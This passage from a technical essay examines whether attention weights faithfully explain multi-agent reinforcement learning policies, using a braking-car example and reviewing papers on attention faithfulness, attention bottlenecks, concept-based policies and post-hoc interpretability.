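| B | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.87 |

The weighted sum is about 0.52, so the car brakes with probability 0.90, as it did before supervision. The cross-entropy has fallen from 1.61 to 0.11, but the car brakes because of A, which has one-eighteenth of B's weight.

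Training on reward can produce this pattern because it changes the values, which the supervision loss doesn't train. If the extra attention to B makes the car brake too often, training on reward will quickly shrink B's value. The car then drives much as it did before, even though its attention weights have changed.

Showing each attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector would reveal the problem without reducing performance. Making all value vectors the same length would prevent it, but a teammate with nothing useful to report would then contribute as much per unit of attention as one with an urgent warning. The policy could reduce the first teammate's influence only by attending to it less, which the supervision loss might penalize.

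*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) addresses the related problem that different weights can produce the same weighted sum. It removes the component of the weights that can't affect the sum and calls the rest "efficient attention". For the original braking car, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gave the same sum as weights of 0, 0.013 and 0.987. The efficient attention is 0.47, 0.14 and 0.40 in both cases.

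The correction makes the explanation unique but not faithful, because B still has the smallest number even though B was the teammate whose removal would have made the car drive on. The correction also changes nothing when only one set of weights can produce the sum, as is usually the case in a small team with long value vectors, such as five teammates with 64 numbers each.

### Is attention explanation?

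Language model researchers have argued since 2019 about how much it matters that different attention weights can lead to the same output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the networks had a recurrent encoder, which reads the text word by word in both directions before the attention layer weights the results.

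For each text, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but barely changed the prediction (by at most 0.01 in the classification tasks). They often found very different weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Weights that highlighted "was" gave practically the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so highlighting either of them is misleading. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes. A few words probably decide those cases, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

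Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace searched for the alternative weights separately for each text. A trained network computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, and might never produce the alternatives. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers *an* explanation, not the only one, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

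Moving nearly all the car's attention from A to C by hand leaves the probability of braking at 0.90, so the search can establish that the decision doesn't depend on that particular set of weights. But only a replacement test can show what the car would do if B sent a different message.

Wiegreffe and Pinter propose several tests of their own. In one, they trained the network with equal weights on all words to find out whether it needed attention. In another, they used the recurrent network's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately from its neighbours. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

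| Task | Recurrent network, learned weights | Recurrent network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, weights from the recurrent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 |
| Single sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 |

On two sets of news texts, equal attention weights did almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets from their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same reasoning applies to multi-agent tasks such as Cooperative Navigation, where agents did just as well with equal weights, so it would not be surprising if alternative weights also worked there.

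The simple network did better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself, so those weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This is good evidence against the view that attention is arbitrary. However, transferring weights in this way would be a poor test of supervised attention, because if a simulator labels the right teammates, attention that matches the labels will help a second policy whether or not the first policy bases its decisions on those teammates.

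Another of their tests has the same limitation. They trained eight copies of the recurrent network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. Attention was surprisingly stable on the single sentences but varied a lot on notes without diabetes. Supervision would make attention similar across the copies because they all have the same target, even if each copy based its decisions on something different.

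Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that training can make a model's attention misleading while barely changing its predictions, although such attention was usually a poor guide for the simple network.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They defend it mainly as a plausible explanation, and point out that judging plausibility requires human evaluation, which Jain and Wallace didn't do. Their concession matters more than their defence to someone investigating why a car braked, who needs more than a plausible account.

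Jain and Wallace suggest that tying attention to human rationales, the words people mark as their reasons for an answer, may be a promising way forward. One of them had earlier presented supervised attention as a source of interpretability. But a match with human rationales is again evidence of plausibility. To test whether this training also makes attention more faithful, researchers would have to delete the marked words and compare the effect with that of the same deletion on a network trained without rationales.

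### Inputs that mix before attention

Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes much of the trouble. By the time the attention layer weights the word "waste", the vector in that position may contain information from the whole review. They compared recurrent encoders with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, and calculated the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients:

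| Task | Recurrent encoder | Separate words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews classified as negative | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes classified as acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Short stories, two facts needed | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Some of the agreement for separate words follows from the formula, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated the gradients. But they also deleted words one at a time, which avoids this problem. Attention again matched the results much better for the simple encoder, with a correlation about 0.375 higher on average.

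Inputs mix in the same way when agents exchange messages in several rounds. Suppose only C can see the lorry round the corner, and it tells B in the first round. In the second, B sends the car a message that includes the warning, and the car puts all its attention on B, as the target requires. Deleting B's message stops the car from braking, so the weight looks faithful, but the car would also have driven on if C had seen an empty road. Replacing C's second message would not reveal this dependence on C's observation. A researcher would have to change that observation before the first round and recompute all the messages.

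The simplest remedy is to let the car attend only to what each teammate observed directly. The car then gets no relayed information, which is a serious loss if C is out of range. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the simple encoder did about as well as the recurrent one at classifying texts but markedly worse at answering questions.

Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the mixing instead. Their single agent, STICA, divides an image into objects and represents each with its own vector. It learns a model of how the objects move and trains its policy inside that model. A small network gives each object *k* a score $p_k$ between 0 and 1 for how likely the object is to matter to the decision. Every attention layer then multiplies its ordinary weights by factors based on these scores and rescales the results to add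 up to 1.

Multiplying out the matrices in the paper gives a factor of $p_k$ when the action attends to object *k*. When object *m* attends to object *k*, the factor is

$$p_m p_k + (1 - p_m)(1 - p_k)$$

Suppose the lorry has a score of 0 and B has a score of 1. The action and B both give the lorry a factor of 0, so information about the lorry can't reach the action through B. But if B's score is 0.5, B attends to the lorry with a factor of 0.5, and the action attends to B with a factor of 0.5. The supposedly irrelevant lorry can then affect the action through B, even though the action gives it no direct attention. The scores fully block irrelevant information only if they are all close to 0 or 1.

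On eight simulated robot tasks, STICA's average score was 5.49 times that of ordinary PPO, compared with 4.06 times for the best competing agent. STICA lost clearly to that agent on only one task, one of the simplest, where it scored 13.63 to the other agent's 19.13. On the two tasks where Nishimoto and Matsubara removed parts of the system, the causal attention made a substantial difference.

However, the word "causal" overstates what the method does. Nishimoto and Matsubara explain that they mean dependency between the network's inputs, not causal inference. They support their claim of interpretability with maps in which the attention falls on the target and, in the policy, on some other objects. Moving one of those objects and measuring the change in the action would be a better test. STICA also needs to separate the scene into objects correctly. In a team that exchanges messages, the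 inputs are already separate because each message has a known sender.

### Routes around the attention layer

Mixing makes it unclear what a weight refers to, and information can also bypass the attention layer. Suppose the car's final layers receive both the weighted sum of its teammates' messages and its own radar signal. B reports that it is braking, the car attends to B as trained, and the car brakes. But the radar also shows the gap closing, and that signal alone may have caused the braking. If B's message and the radar signal always occur together in training, the policy can get the same reward without using the message.

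Memory is another such route. Two steps ago, C warned of the lorry, and the car attended to C. Now B is the target and the car attends to B, but it brakes because it has stored C's warning. The attention weights matched their target at both steps, but someone who looks only at the current weights will wrongly conclude that the car is braking because of B.

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, removed the direct route for single agents in Atari games. Their network turns each frame into a grid of keys and values. A recurrent network produces four queries from its previous state, before it has any information from the new frame. Each query yields one weighted sum over the grid. The new frame can affect the action only through these four sums, an arrangement known as an attention bottleneck.

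They tested whether the low weights mattered by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaling the rest. The scores in four games hardly changed. This test intervenes directly on the acting network's attention, and it supports the view that dark areas of the heatmap can be ignored. It is weaker evidence about the bright areas. In the original braking car, no teammate would fall below the cut-off of 0.07. Removing B would take a cut-off of about a third of the largest weight, and the probability of braking would then drop from 0.90 to 0.12.

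In Seaquest, Mott and colleagues also inserted an extra fish into the picture at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot did nothing because the fish wasn't in the game, and the agent turned back and fired again. Because of the bottleneck, the picture could affect these actions only through the attention layer, so this is better evidence than the same scene would be for an ordinary policy, though it is only one example.

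The effect on performance varied greatly between games. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is a human player's score.

| Game | Standard agent without bottleneck | Agent with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 50.9% | 1,138.9% |
| Seaquest | 8.5% | 546.5% |
| Kangaroo | 178.9% | 0.6% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 2.1% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 12.3% |

Across all the games, the agent with the bottleneck had the higher median score, 407.1% against 284.5%. Its near-zero scores would be alarming in a real application, but the bottleneck may not have caused all of them. The standard agent had a deeper image network, and a recurrent agent without a bottleneck also failed in several games, including some where the other two did well.

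The agent still has memory despite the bottleneck, because it uses two recurrent networks. The first processes the frames before attention is applied, so each point on the grid can contain information from earlier frames and from neighbouring points. The second retains information from earlier sums and also receives the last action and reward. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may not fully explain a decision. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, one head mainly affected the move and another mainly affected the estimate of future reward, so even a bright area on a map may have had little to do with the move.

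A designer could remove the memory, but agents with partial views often need it. The designer could instead store past messages separately and let the policy attend to them, so that C's old warning gets its own weight. The list of inputs then grows with every step, and each stored message would need a target. For an existing policy, a researcher can replace the memory with one from an episode where C sent no warning and check whether the car still brakes.

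Gates are a stricter version of the bottleneck. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so a teammate with a weight of 0.05 and a value of 8 can decide the action, as in the first example. A closed gate blocks that teammate completely. I2C's gate blocks messages that an agent doesn't request. Jain and Wallace regard models that select a few inputs as promising, because the selected inputs are responsible for the output by construction.

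The gate only narrows the cause of a decision to the group of messages it admits, though. If it admits A and B, the car may have acted on either. A gate that inspects a message before blocking it can also leak information about that message, because the pattern of open and closed gates depends on it. A yes-or-no choice is harder to train than a soft weight, because a small change in the gate's score usually leaves the choice the same. The reward therefore provides no ordinary gradient, and designers have to use separate labels, random sampling or an approximation. A wrongly closed gate also does more harm than a low weight, since a car that has blocked the lorry's message can't brake in response to it.

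### Targets that fail in new situations

An attention target that is correct throughout training can be wrong afterwards. Suppose the simulator always marks the vehicle directly ahead as relevant, which is correct on its roads. The trained car then comes to a crossing where a tram is approaching from the side, and it still attends to the vehicle ahead. The attention loss under the simulator's rule would be near zero, because that rule doesn't mark the tram as relevant.

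Attention weights do little to show when a decision depends on something other than the attention targets, because a person can't compare a weight of 0.9 with anything on the road. A predicted fact is easier to check. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) trains teams whose policies first predict a list of such facts, called concepts, and then choose actions from the predictions. Like supervised attention, the method adds a loss to the reinforcement learning objective, but its labels describe the world rather than where the policy should attend.

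Their agents play a game of tag in which one team defends a goal against another. The concepts include whether an opponent is within range, which opponent to pursue, which side the attackers are coming from, and the opponents' relative positions and orientations. One version of the policy acts on the concepts alone. Another predicts only the first three kinds of concept and has an additional direct path that carries other information to the action. Zabounidis and colleagues trained both in simulation, then ran them on real robots without further training. They also let a program replace wrong predictions with the true values at every step. The win rates for two defenders against two attackers were:

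| Policy | Simulation | Simulation, corrected | Robots | Robots, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Fewer concepts, with direct path | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| No concepts | 0.19 | | 0.35 | |

On the robots, the concepts-only policy predicted concepts much less accurately. It misjudged the attackers' strategy 53% of the time, up from 7%, and which opponent to pursue 92% of the time, up from 20%. Correcting the concepts raised its wins from 5 to 19 out of 20 games. So the later layers still worked in the new situation, and the errors came from the part that predicts the concepts. Attention weights alone could not have distinguished a failure to predict concepts from a failure in the later layers.

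The results also suggest that the policy doesn't encode extra information in small deviations from the correct values, as Concept-PPO's attention would have to do to convey the ball's position. If the policy depended on such deviations, replacing its predictions with the true values should have hurt its performance in simulation, and it didn't.

Zabounidis and colleagues also forced individual concepts to fixed values. When they set "within range" to true, agents became much more likely to try to tag an opponent. When they set the attackers' strategy to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side. These interventions show that the concepts affect actions in ways that match their names. Similar tests would be valuable for supervised attention.

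The second policy lacked the position and orientation concepts, which could explain its failure on the robots without any contribution from the direct path. When the researchers corrected only the other three concepts in the concepts-only policy, it won 20% of its games on the robots, no better than without corrections. A fair test of the direct path's effect would give both policies the same concepts.

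Partial corrections can also hurt performance. Correcting position and orientation alone gave a win rate of 0.80, but adding the range and target corrections reduced it to 0.60. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this partly to worse predictions of the attackers' strategy. With 20 games per condition, chance could also explain some of the difference.

The designer has to list every fact the policy needs. Without position and orientation, the concepts-only policy won only 23% of its games, even in simulation. Training also requires a correct label for every concept. Correcting the concepts while the agents act requires their true values, which here came from a program and a motion-capture system. A person could hardly correct 13 numbers per robot at every step, though they might manage one or two that change slowly, such as the attackers' strategy.

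In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid the labels by letting agents learn their own concepts. In their method, ELV, each agent turns its history into a small set of concept vectors and uses a weighted sum of them to estimate how good each action is. ELV adds together two sets of attention weights, one reflecting how relevant each concept is to the team's overall situation and the other reflecting how it interacts with the other agents' concepts.

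This saves the designer from writing the list, but a person then has to work out what each concept means. All of an agent's concept vectors come from the same hidden state, so the inputs are already mixed before the attention weights are applied. A further loss trains the concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation. This grounds the concepts in what the agent observes, but it also means a concept could contain much more than its eventual name suggests. The other agents' concepts also help set the weights, so a teammate can change an agent's action even though the final sum includes only the agent's own concepts.

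### Explaining the policy after training

All of these remedies require a designer to choose the network before training. Poupart and colleagues argue that multi-agent research should put more effort into explaining existing policies. They contend that networks designed to be interpretable are hard to scale to many agents, often perform worse and may not capture behaviour that emerges from the agents' interaction. Methods applied after training leave the policy unchanged, and researchers can use them on systems they can't redesign.

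Some of the methods they recommend address the failures described above. Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. A researcher could copy the car's memory from a run with C's warning into a run without it and see whether the car brakes. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect a fact, such as "a lorry is coming", from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the policy might not use it, so an intervention is also needed. Poupart and colleagues also propose causal interventions to find out what learned messages mean to the agents that receive them.

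The position paper describes the proposed uses in multi-agent systems as speculative. It also warns that saliency maps have known shortcomings, that interpretability methods can create illusions, and that the resulting measures often predict behaviour poorly. It calls for better evaluation, including tests in situations outside the training data.

The evidence on performance is more mixed than they imply. The attention bottleneck raised the median Atari score, and the concept policies beat the policy without concepts in every simulated team size. But the bottleneck also failed completely in some games, and the concept policies benefited from facts that experts had chosen for one game. The case for explaining the policy after training is much stronger for a large team in a task that nobody can describe so neatly.

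Researchers can also use the two approaches together. A supervised policy needs the same interventions after training as any other, because its attention loss can't show which of these routes it uses. Supervision can shorten the testing by suggesting which teammate to test first. If replacing B's message doesn't change what the car does, the researcher can test the car's radar, its memory and the teammates with small weights.
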